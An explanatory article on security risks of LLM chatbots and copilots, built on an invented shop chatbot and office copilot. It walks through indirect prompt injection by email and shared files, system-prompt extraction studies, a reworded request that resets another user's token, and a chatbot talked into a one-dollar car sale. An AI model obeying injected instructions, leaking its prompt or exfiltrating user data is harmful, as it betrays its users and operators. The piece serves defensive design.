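# Security risks of LLM chatbots and copilots, and how application architecture changes them

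## How an LLM application is put together

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. It cannot by itself do anything else, such as look up an order or open a mailbox. An LLM application is the ordinary software that developers build around a model to turn its output into a reply on a screen or an action in another system. The security of chatbots and assistants depends largely on what this software gives the model as input and what it does with the output.

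A public chatbot is an LLM application that answers customers or anonymous visitors on a company's behalf. A copilot works for someone inside the organisation, with that person's access rights. An office copilot reads and acts on an employee's mail, files and calendar, while a developer copilot reads a code repository and may edit files and run commands. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, puts customer-service chatbots and office productivity tools into a single class, "enterprise applications". Much of the risk depends on whose access rights an application uses, and this grouping hides that difference, though it may be adequate for cataloguing web vulnerabilities.

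### A shop's chatbot and an office copilot

Two invented applications make the parts concrete. An online shop runs a support chatbot on its website. Anyone can open it, and customers who log in can ask about their orders. The chatbot has an index of the shop's help pages, read access to the order database, and a connection to the refund API. (An API, or application programming interface, is a set of operations that one program offers to others; this one offers to pay a given sum back on a given order.)

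A company gives the office copilot to all its staff. An employee might ask it to summarise a mail thread or draft a report. It can search and send mail, open shared files, search the web, and run short programs in a code tool, for example to add up the columns of a spreadsheet.

Each of these parts adds text to the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer.

| Part | Text it adds to the context | Possible authors of that text | What it can change |
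|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: help-page index | Passages from help pages | Shop staff | Nothing |
| Shop: order database | Order records | The shop's systems, and customers (names, delivery notes) | Nothing, with read-only access |
| Shop: refund API | A confirmation or an error | The payment system | Moves money |
| Copilot: mail | Messages and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Sends messages |
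| Copilot: shared files | Documents | Colleagues, clients, suppliers | Files, if it has editing rights |
| Copilot: web search | Extracts from pages | Anyone | Nothing directly, though the search terms leave the company |
| Copilot: code tool | Program output | Depends on what the program read | Files in its workspace |

### One request, step by step

Suppose a logged-in customer asks the shop's chatbot where her parcel is, and whether she can have the delivery charge back.

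The program starts by assembling the context. It puts the system prompt first, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to be polite, stick to questions about the shop, and refund the delivery charge if a parcel is more than a week late. It then adds the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the new message. The program may also search the help-page index for passages about late parcels and add those, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The tool descriptions are text, like the rest of the context. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that they go into the system message and count towards the model's limit on input length.

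The model now produces either an answer for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, such as "look up order" and an order number. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's equivalent guide for the Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Nothing happens in the database until ordinary program code reads the request and runs the query. The code appends the result to the context, then sends the tool descriptions, question, tool call and result to the model again. The model may then produce another tool call, for the refund, which the code also carries out. This repeats until the model produces plain text, which the program passes to the customer's browser. The browser displays the text and, in many applications, turns parts of it into formatting, images and clickable links.

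Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of this loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, either a tool call or a message to the user, and $f$ is the model. The user's request is $p$, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ is stored memory, which in this scheme includes the system prompt. The tilde means the action is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on everything to the right of the bar. So once the code has fetched an order record, a delivery note inside it affects how likely the next action is to be a refund. The system prompt affects this too, probably much more, but nothing in the formula guarantees that it can prevent a refund.

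The developer can intervene at several points, including when choosing what goes into the context. Singh and colleagues imagine a shop assistant whose order system returns hidden fields with each order, such as session identifiers and internal customer numbers. The website never displayed these fields, but they are now in the context, and the model can repeat them to whoever asks.

Code can also block a tool call before it runs, but the developer does not always control this step. Anthropic can run web search, web fetching and code execution tools on its own servers, and several searches may finish before the developer's program receives anything. A company that builds its office copilot this way leaves any check on individual searches to the provider.

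### Why instructions and data arrive together

The model receives its context as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits all text. Developers use role tags to mark where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool result begins and ends. Trained models tend to give the system prompt priority over the user's message and to treat tool results as information, not instructions. Training does not guarantee this behavior, and the tags are part of the same token sequence as the text they label.

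Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well the tags separate roles inside a model. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations, using identical passages of web text wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. In an ordinary conversation about gardening, the classifiers identified the model's own intermediate reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85 percent when the correct tags were in place and 83 percent when every tag was removed. The writing style alone produced nearly the same internal signal as the label. This was a case study on one fairly small open model, but Ye and colleagues found similar patterns in others, and the measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate was 2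 percent when the classifiers measured the least role confusion and 70 percent when they measured the most.

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Careless programs used to paste a visitor's input straight into a query, so a visitor who typed fragments of SQL could change what the query did. Parameterised queries solved this. The program sends a fixed query with a gap in it ("fetch the order with number ___") and supplies the number separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value and never as part of the command.

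*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why this fix does not work for LLMs. A database engine processes commands and values differently, but an LLM only predicts the next token, so it has no separate place for the customer's message. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train the model to give them less weight. Both make an attack harder, but the underlying technology still does not separate instructions from data. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

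Partial substitutes exist outside the model. OpenAI offers a strict mode that forces a tool call to match a fixed format, so that an order number has to be a number, but it doesn't check whether it is the right order. Some newer designs go further and keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the user types text that makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. For example, the shop's system prompt limits the chatbot to questions about the shop, but a visitor gets it to write a limerick about his cat. The shop pays for a few dozen tokens, and nobody is harmed.

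In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into content that the model later reads for someone else. Suppose a supplier's brochure contains a line in tiny print asking any software that summarises it to end with a pun. An employee asks the office copilot for a summary and gets one that ends with a pun. She didn't type that instruction, and she won't know where the pun came from unless she reads the small print.

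When the term "prompt injection" appeared in 2022, people assumed that the attacker was the person at the keyboard. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of attacks by someone else, whose text reaches the model indirectly. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They also classified its possible effects, from data theft and fraud to messages that spread themselves between mailboxes, and the routes by which the text arrives. An attacker can leave it where a search will find it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. Those products have changed considerably since 2023, but an office copilot still takes in text by all of these routes.

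A copilot sometimes should follow instructions it finds in a document, as when the employee asks it to work through a checklist she keeps in a shared file. Siu and colleagues allow for this in their definitions. They count an injection as indirect when the instruction comes from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task, and as direct when an authorised user's text conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the system prompt. One of their examples is a request to delete a particular file, which can be routine in one setting and sabotage in another, so software that looks only at the wording cannot tell which it is.

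### Whose rights the program uses

How much damage an injection can do depends on what the program is allowed to do. Authentication establishes who somebody is, and authorisation settles whether that person may do a particular thing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two because they fail differently, and adds that a model's tool call is neither. The call is a proposed action, and something other than the model has to decide whether to allow it.

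*LLMs in Applications*, from Include Security, describes a support chatbot that authenticates users correctly but doesn't enforce authorisation. The chatbot can reset a customer's access token (a kind of password for programs). Eve has logged in, and the program correctly gives the model her identity. But the only rule against resetting Bob's token is in the system prompt, and the account API doesn't check whether Eve is allowed to do it. Her first request to reset Bob's token fails, but a reworded one succeeds. Include Security would ideally give the chatbot no access to such a function. If the business needs it, the program should attach Eve's login credential to each request where the model cannot change it, and the API should use that credential to identify the account. The model can then choose the operation but not the account. OpenAI gives similar advice for reliability. If the program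 already knows the order number, code should pass it to the refund tool so that the model doesn't have to supply it.

The program can present its own credential or the user's. A service account is an identity that belongs to the program. If the shop's chatbot queries the order database through a service account, every query comes from the same caller, whichever customer is typing, and the database will return any order that this caller may read. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security firm NCC Group, describes the general pattern, in which users reach data through an interface that restricts them and the model reaches the same data by bypassing that interface.

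With delegated rights, the user gives the application some of her own access rights, usually through a token issued under OAuth, the standard websites use to request access to someone's calendar, for example. Siu and colleagues draw such permissions as a graph, with a line from user A to A's calendar but none to B's. A copilot with A's delegated rights can therefore open A's calendar but not B's. This limits whose data the copilot can open, but it does little to limit what the copilot uses its access for. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission to send email does not specify the recipient, the subject, or the task. If an employee has the right to forward the salary list to an outside address, her copilot has that right too.

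An LLM application can become what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate rights that someone tricks into using them on behalf of a person who lacks them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) breaks the definition into four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy holds it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The classic case is a compiler, a program that translates source code. It had the right to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user asked it for debugging output and named the billing file in that directory as the output file. The compiler then overwrote the billing file.

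The shop's chatbot on a service account closely fits this pattern, because it has access to other people's orders and the customer doesn't. If the chatbot ran with the customer's own rights instead, the customer couldn't trick it into revealing those orders. The office copilot is harder to fix because it needs the employee's rights to be useful, and the person without those rights is whoever wrote the email or web page it reads. It also combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which the developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. A programmer could repair the compiler by having it check the file name against the user's own permissions. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", for which no such repair exists, and recommends that developers limit what it can do when it goes wrong.

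One such limit is a check on every call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between listing the tools a model may use and deciding whether to allow a particular call with particular values. For example, an application can list a refund tool and check that 40 is a number without checking whether 40 euros should go to this account today. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three toolkits for building such applications: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. By default, all three restrict the list of tools, but none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers specific versions of the code. It does not claim to have found a bug, since the toolkits leave that check to the developer. A developer who relies on the defaults without knowing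 this ends up with a refund tool that accepts any well-formed amount the model writes, up to any limits set by the payment system.

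## Who attacks a chatbot, who attacks a copilot, and what they want

A refund tool that accepts any well-formed amount is dangerous only if an attacker can influence the model that calls it. An attacker can type directly into the shop's public chatbot on its website. He can't chat with the office copilot directly, so he has to leave text somewhere the copilot will read it while working for someone else. He can attack the developer copilot in much the same way, except that it reads code and can run commands.

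| | Public chatbot | Office copilot | Developer copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attacker | The person typing | Anyone who can get text into mail, files or web pages | Anyone who can get text into code, documentation or bug reports |
| Usual victim | The company, or another customer | The employee and her employer | The developer, her employer, and people who use the software |
| Whose rights the application uses | The company's (service account) or the customer's | The employee's | The developer's, often with keys stored on her machine |
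| Assets | Customer records, refunds, reputation, the bill for the model | Mail, files, calendar, the employee's good name as a sender | Source code, passwords and keys, build systems |
| Sources of untrusted text | The user's messages, and customer-written fields in records | Incoming mail, shared documents, web pages | Public bug reports, outside packages, web pages |
| Ways out | The reply itself | Sent mail, web requests, links and images in answers | Network commands, published code changes, web requests |
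| Does the attacker see the reply? | Yes, every time | Usually not | Usually not, unless the copilot publishes its work |

### One hostile sentence in two applications

Suppose an attacker writes a single sentence asking the assistant to find the latest payment details and email them to an outside address.

Suppose an attacker asks a shop's chatbot to fetch other customers' orders and email them to him. The chatbot has no tool for sending mail, so the email fails whatever the model does. But if the chatbot uses an unrestricted service account, the model can still fetch the orders and print them in the chat window, where he can read them. If code ties each query to his account, he gets only his own order history.

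Either way he reads the answer and can try again. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) describes how attackers often begin with harmless-looking questions about an assistant's tools, its permissions and what it refuses, then write a request that fits that application. Meiri's team at the internet company Akamai studied more than 170 deployed assistants and saw that an assistant may resist a direct request for sensitive data but still describe its tools and limits. Akamai is about to sell a detector for such questions, and Meiri doesn't say how many assistants did this. The pattern is still plausible, and it gives the shop a chance to log every message in the exchange and block a visitor who keeps probing.

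He attacks the office copilot by putting the same sentence in an email to an employee. Nothing happens until she asks the copilot to summarise her morning's mail. The program then adds his message to the context. If the model follows the sentence, it searches her mailbox, finds an invoice with bank details and proposes an email to the outside address. The mail system checks whether she is allowed to read the invoice and to email people outside the company. She is, so the email goes out under her name. If she had typed the sentence herself, perhaps to send an invoice to the accountant, the same tool calls would have been ordinary work. EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, also began with an email.

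If this attacker receives nothing, he can't tell whether a spam filter removed his message, the employee never used the copilot that day, or the model ignored his instructions. He can partly make up for this by sending the message to thousands of people and, since many office copilots are commercial products, by rehearsing on his own account. The employee has little reason to suspect anything, since she asked for a summary and got one.

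Developers who think only of the shop's attacker may miss this. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people take "prompt injection", a term he coined, to mean a user tricking a model into an embarrassing answer, which he calls jailbreaking. They then conclude that the problem belongs to the model's vendor. Developers of an office copilot who reason this way ignore the main threat to it.

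### When the public's text reaches an employee's assistant

Some companies run a chatbot and a copilot on the same records. For example, an attacker who is a customer of a shop can write a delivery note, which the support chatbot repeats only to him. If an employee later asks her copilot to go through the late deliveries and draft apologies, the copilot reads the note with her rights, including access to her mailbox and files, although the attacker had only a customer's rights when he wrote it.

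Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a real case, ForcedLeak, in which text from a public sales-enquiry form reached Salesforce's assistant for employees. Software projects have the same problem. GitHub, the code-hosting site, offers a server that connects assistants to its data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking LLM applications to outside tools. Willison recounts an exploit in which an attacker files a public bug report and a developer's assistant reads it. The assistant can also read the developer's private code and publish what it finds in a proposed change to a project, so in this case the attacker sees the result.

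A developer who decides which text to trust by where it is stored will get these cases wrong. The order database is internal, but some of its fields contain text typed by strangers, as do job applications, product reviews and support tickets. Even the summary a public chatbot writes when it hands a conversation to staff may contain the visitor's instructions, because the model wrote it from the visitor's text.

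### Curious employees and malicious insiders

Some misuse needs no injection. Suppose an employee asks the office copilot what the managers earn. Years ago, someone in the personnel department accidentally shared the salary list with the whole company, and nobody noticed because they didn't know where to look. The copilot finds it in seconds. The employee had permission to open the file and the model did what she asked, so neither a filter for hostile text nor an access check would have stopped her. The company has to correct the file permissions, preferably before it switches the copilot on.

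An employee who means harm has more options. He can ask the copilot to collect the client list before he leaves for a competitor, and the logs will show a member of staff using a company tool. His permissions may be appropriate for his job, in which case the company can only limit how much he retrieves and try to detect unusual activity.

The insider can also plant instructions in a shared document and wait for his manager's copilot to read them with the manager's rights. This works like the email attack, but the insider knows the file names and can practise on the same copilot, and the manager sees a document from a colleague. Fewer insiders threaten the shop's chatbot, though anyone who can edit the help pages can change what it tells customers.

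### The lethal trifecta applied to both examples

Developers can't list everyone who might attack, but they can check what an attack could achieve. A quick test for the risk of data theft is whether an application combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. The last condition is easy to meet by accident, because Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click. He lists 17 products in which researchers had reported such attacks by June 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route for sending data out.

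The office copilot meets all three conditions, and it can hardly do its job without private data and incoming mail. That leaves the developer to restrict the ways data can get out, which include sent mail, search terms and whatever the answer makes the browser load. Willison reports that in June 2026 OpenAI began offering a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests. It does not stop injected text from reaching the model. He infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings give weaker protection.

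For the shop's chatbot, the developer can restrict only the access to private data. A chatbot has to read visitors' messages, which are untrusted content, and it has to reply, which gives it a way to send data out. If code limits the chatbot's order database queries to the logged-in customer's records, it can show him nothing that he couldn't already see on his account page. If it queries the database through an unrestricted service account, it meets all three conditions even without an email or web tool.

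The trifecta does not cover the refund tool, because someone who obtains a false refund steals money and no data.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens it to cover actions. It sets a limit for as long as nobody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent (an LLM application that can act through tools) should have no more than two of these properties:

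- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. A new session starts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves the action or by "another reliable means of validation".

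Meta uses the example of an invented Email-Bot that closely resembles the office copilot. A spam message tells the bot to gather the contents of the inbox and forward them. The developer can remove [A] by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, though a trusted colleague may still forward a supplier's brochure. Removing [B] means running the bot without real private data, which defeats its purpose. To restrict [C], the developer can let the bot write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. For the office copilot, restricting [C] looks the most practical. The copilot could draft anything and write freely to colleagues, but ask before sending a message outside the company.

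Web search needs separate treatment because the search terms themselves leave the company. Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties during a session, but in one direction only. The copilot could research a topic on the web before it opens any private file, then lose web access for the rest of the session. The web pages might still contain hostile instructions, but by the time the model receives private data, it has no connection to send it through.

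The shop's chatbot has all three properties. Strangers write to it, it reads orders and reaches the payment system, and its refunds move money. Meta's example of a public-facing application is a travel assistant that asks a person to confirm every booking or deposit. This works because the traveller would be the one to lose money. At the shop, the customer asking for the refund may be the attacker, who would confirm it. Either a member of staff has to approve the refund, or code has to check that the parcel is more than a week late and that the sum equals the delivery charge.

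In Meta's coding example, an agent can access and change production systems, so the developer has to restrict [A], the agent's exposure to untrusted input. Meta proposes filtering everything the agent reads by who wrote it, with a person reviewing text that the filter has wrongly blocked. A developer copilot that reads public bug reports could not do part of its job under this restriction.

### Objections to the two tests

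In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because his trifecta covers only data theft. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm without any private data. For example, if the shop's chatbot had no access to orders and could only book collections for returned goods, a visitor could still fill every slot for a month.

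Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that [B] includes any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter for security. The shop's booking calendar would then count as sensitive, and the chatbot would have all three properties. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The rule holds under Ayzenberg's reading, but before applying it the developer has to decide which systems are sensitive, which is a large part of the work.

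An agent can cause harm without changing state. Suppose the copilot can read but not send, and a hostile email leads it to put the wrong bank account number in a summary. The employee then pays that account herself. Meta says that the rule does not cover misinformation in an answer, which it classes as a lower-consequence result of prompt injection. That classification probably understates the harm to a company that has paid a fraudster. The rule also leaves out harm without an attacker, such as a model deleting the wrong folder.

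The session is also an awkward unit because many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing LLM applications, points out that an injection written into this memory affects every later session that reads it. A developer who starts a new session to get rid of untrusted text therefore has to clear the memory too, or treat it as untrusted.

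A user's click on "approve" is hard to call a reliable safeguard. Willison reports an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine requests for permission, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic check, which would have blocked 89 percent of those commands, and people may be more careful with their own files than in a paid test. Restricting who can receive messages can fail too. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages without approval only to the user's own inbox, but opening those messages could load images that passed data to an outside server.

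Others may find the rule too strict. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with the automatic check. An Anthropic employee said the company should have announced the result as "defeating the lethal trifecta". Meta presents its rule as temporary, so evidence of this kind could eventually justify dropping it. But the test covered 72 scenarios in a coding tool, which reveals little about the risk to an assistant that reads email. Even if the attempts were independent, 720 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 percent, and at that rate an attacker who emails thousands of employees would probably still succeed. Willison wants more independent confirmation, which seems right because Anthropic paid for the test.

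### The OWASP list and its incident data

Neither test shows how often each kind of failure happens. The best-known attempt to rank these failures is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists many auditors treat as a baseline. OWASP (2026) published the third edition on 3 August 2026.

| Rank in 2026 | Entry | Rank in 2025 | An instance in the running examples |
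|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | An email redirects the office copilot |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The chatbot prints another customer's order |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The refund tool accepts any amount |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The company installs a model file that someone has tampered with |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone plants false text in the help-page index |
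| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A visitor runs up the shop's bill for the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The chatbot invents a returns policy |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | The chatbot reveals its tools and refund rules |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Document search returns another department's file |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The browser runs part of a reply as code |

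OWASP sorts risks by weakness rather than by attacker, so its ranking is the same for a chatbot and a copilot. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents. It covers models that use tools, keep memory and trigger further events. Both lists apply to the office copilot.

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the project's co-founder Steve Wilson, reports that 6,639 of these records had enough detail for software classifiers to sort. Votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders said that one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgement of hundreds of people, though a wide gap between the votes and the incident data could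 still change an entry's rank.

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but incidents alone would have put it outside the top ten. OWASP attributes the low incident ranking to defensive work, saying "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, calls this the main reason prompt injection kept first place. The final ranking cannot have been a simple weighted average of ranks, because an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, well behind one that came second in both and scored 2. Either the project combined more detailed scores or its judgement about defences influenced the result.

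The data can't establish Invicti's further claim that low incident counts mean the defences are working, because counts would also be low if attackers had tried less often or few victims had noticed. The employee whose copilot forwards an invoice may never find out, and a provider that repairs its own online service may never add a record to a public database. Classification also affects the counts. If someone injects text into a copilot and steals a file, a classifier that assigns a single category may count the incident under disclosure, its result, rather than injection, its cause. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models learn to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that defences explain most of the gap.

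Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. One reason may be that it is easier to notice, since a customer who gets a false answer can take a screenshot and complain, while a stolen file leaves the original in place. Invicti also quotes OWASP's explanation that a wrong answer can now trigger a tool call and become a wrong action. This matters for the shop because its chatbot can pay a refund that nobody is owed, even without an attacker.

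Raw counts also can't be converted into rates, because nobody knows how many chatbots and copilots were running or how many attacks people attempted on each. Nobody knows how much damage each incident did either, and a thousand wrong answers about opening hours may do less than one stolen client list. The data are more useful for finding failures that practitioners had overlooked than for estimating the chance that a particular application will suffer one.

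Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and in this case both the vote and the incidents supported the change. OWASP traces it to tools with more functions than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, and actions that run without confirmation. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. That may be true of an agent whose job is to repair software, but a shop's chatbot can answer questions about parcels without the power to issue unlimited refunds.

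## Public chatbots that only talk: leaked instructions, false promises and cost

Suppose the shop takes away every tool. Its chatbot now has a system prompt and the public help pages, and all it can do is answer. A visitor who gets control of the model can't obtain a refund or read anyone's order, because the model can't reach either. He can still get hold of the prompt's text, an answer that the shop has to stand behind, or free use of a model that the shop pays for. (If the web page displays replies carelessly, part of a reply can also run as code in the browser.)

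### How hidden instructions leak

The chat window doesn't display the system prompt, but the model reads it, so any part of it can appear in an answer. An instruction never to reveal the prompt makes a leak less likely but can fail, like any other instruction in the prompt. A model that refuses to hand over its instructions may still rework them if asked, because reworking text is an ordinary task for a language model.

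*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites public collections of prompts that outsiders have extracted from more than 30 commercial AI products. It also cites a 2025 study of 14,904 custom GPTs, chatbots that users build on top of ChatGPT, which found 92.2 percent of them vulnerable to prompt extraction.

Serpa and colleagues tested 363 models in their own study, called Nevan. The models came from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many providers' models. The researchers gave each model a short system prompt with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, whether in prose, translation, verse or games. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, chatted with each model as an ordinary user. The researchers counted a capture only when the exact code appeared in a reply, so no one had to judge whether a partial leak mattered.

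The agent captured the code from 296 models, which is 82 percent of the catalogue and 86 percent of the models that gave usable replies. It failed with 50, and the other 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio. Four captures from newer models brought the total to 300, and at least 272 of these took a single message. A language other than English was involved in 170 captures, most often French. But the agent tried French first and dropped each model from the queue once it had the code, so this doesn't show that French works best.

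The headline figure is a poor guide to any particular chatbot, because the catalogue includes many small, old and role-playing models. The 50 models that did not reveal the code include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and most of the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the researcher steered the agent through the hardest cases, it captured the code once in roughly 2,700 more conversations. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 revealed the code, and so did cheaper models that a shop might well choose, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

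A shop can therefore improve its odds a lot by choosing a different model. It still shouldn't rely on the prompt staying hidden, since a failed attack shows only that those techniques failed, and strangers can keep trying others on a public chatbot. The test may also overstate the risk, because the code was meaningless and a model might guard a credit card number more carefully. Outsiders can't check the records yet because the team is keeping them private until a journal accepts the paper.

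### Which leaks do harm

Serpa and colleagues point out that the same 16 characters can be worthless or give access to a customer database, depending on what they are for. The table shows how this applies to the shop.

| Text in the context | What a stranger gains | Where the shop should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on tone and topic | Little, apart from hints for his next attempt | The system prompt |
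| Passages from public help pages | Nothing | The help-page index |
| Draft help pages with next month's prices | News that the shop hasn't announced | Outside the index until publication |
| A discount code for selected customers | Money off | The checkout system, which can check who qualifies |
| An API key | A paid service at the shop's expense | The server's own configuration, which the model never receives |
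| A database password | Possibly every customer's record | The same |
| Customer records | Personal data | Nowhere in this chatbot |

Some instructions contain no secrets but would still look bad in public, such as an order to talk customers out of refunds they are owed. Before launch, a developer can print one complete context, including retrieved passages, and ask whether the company would be willing to publish it on its website. If so, a leak would do almost no harm, and the company doesn't need to spend money preventing one.

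### Wrong answers without an attacker

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a policy page that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

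The case went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation. For this a customer has to show five things:

- the company owed him a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
- it made the statement carelessly
- he reasonably relied on it
- he lost money as a result

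Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

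The Air Canada decision doesn't support the claim that an LLM invented the policy, although some security writers present the case that way, including Vissers in *Real-world attacks on LLM applications*. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it had, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT came out. Rivers' reasoning would apply whether or not the chatbot used an LLM. The decision is a weak precedent, though, because it came from a small-claims tribunal and the airline relied on contract terms that it never submitted.

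A German case of May 2026 carries more weight and is much closer to the shop's chatbot. A cosmetic clinic had a chatbot on its website that, according to the clinic, drew only on the site's own texts. When asked whether the two doctors who run the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes and also gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist. The website had never made these claims about the two doctors, but it had advertised other doctors at the clinic as specialists. The model may have mixed them up, in which case it produced a false answer from accurate text.

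The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for it on every point. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The judges replied that the clinic had decided to use the chatbot and could limit what it said. As evidence, they noted that after the complaint the clinic had added an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the German word for a specialist doctor. This reasoning may overstate how much control an operator has, since a filter for one word doesn't catch the same false claim in other words. The extent of that control matters because the court threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the court allowed an appeal and the judgment was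 not yet final in June.

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a website. The British regulator, the CMA, takes a similar view. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) holds a business responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm supplied the agent, and mentions fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. A warning that AI makes mistakes may not protect a business much either. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes a German ruling on Google's AI search summaries in which the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

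Not every wrong answer from a chatbot becomes a contract. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that a chatbot may have no power to change the company's terms and still mislead a customer who relies on what it says. The article also discusses messages that customers send to a chatbot. A customer who types that she is cancelling her order may have exercised a legal right, but the shop's chatbot has no tool for passing the message on. The problem would be worse if the chatbot replied that her order was now cancelled.

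### The one-dollar car

In 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, tried to make its sales chatbot misbehave. Serpa and colleagues recount that he told it how to respond to customers and then got it to agree to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar as a "legally binding offer". The rules about what the chatbot could agree to existed only as text given to the model, and his text overrode them. The vendor took the chatbot down.

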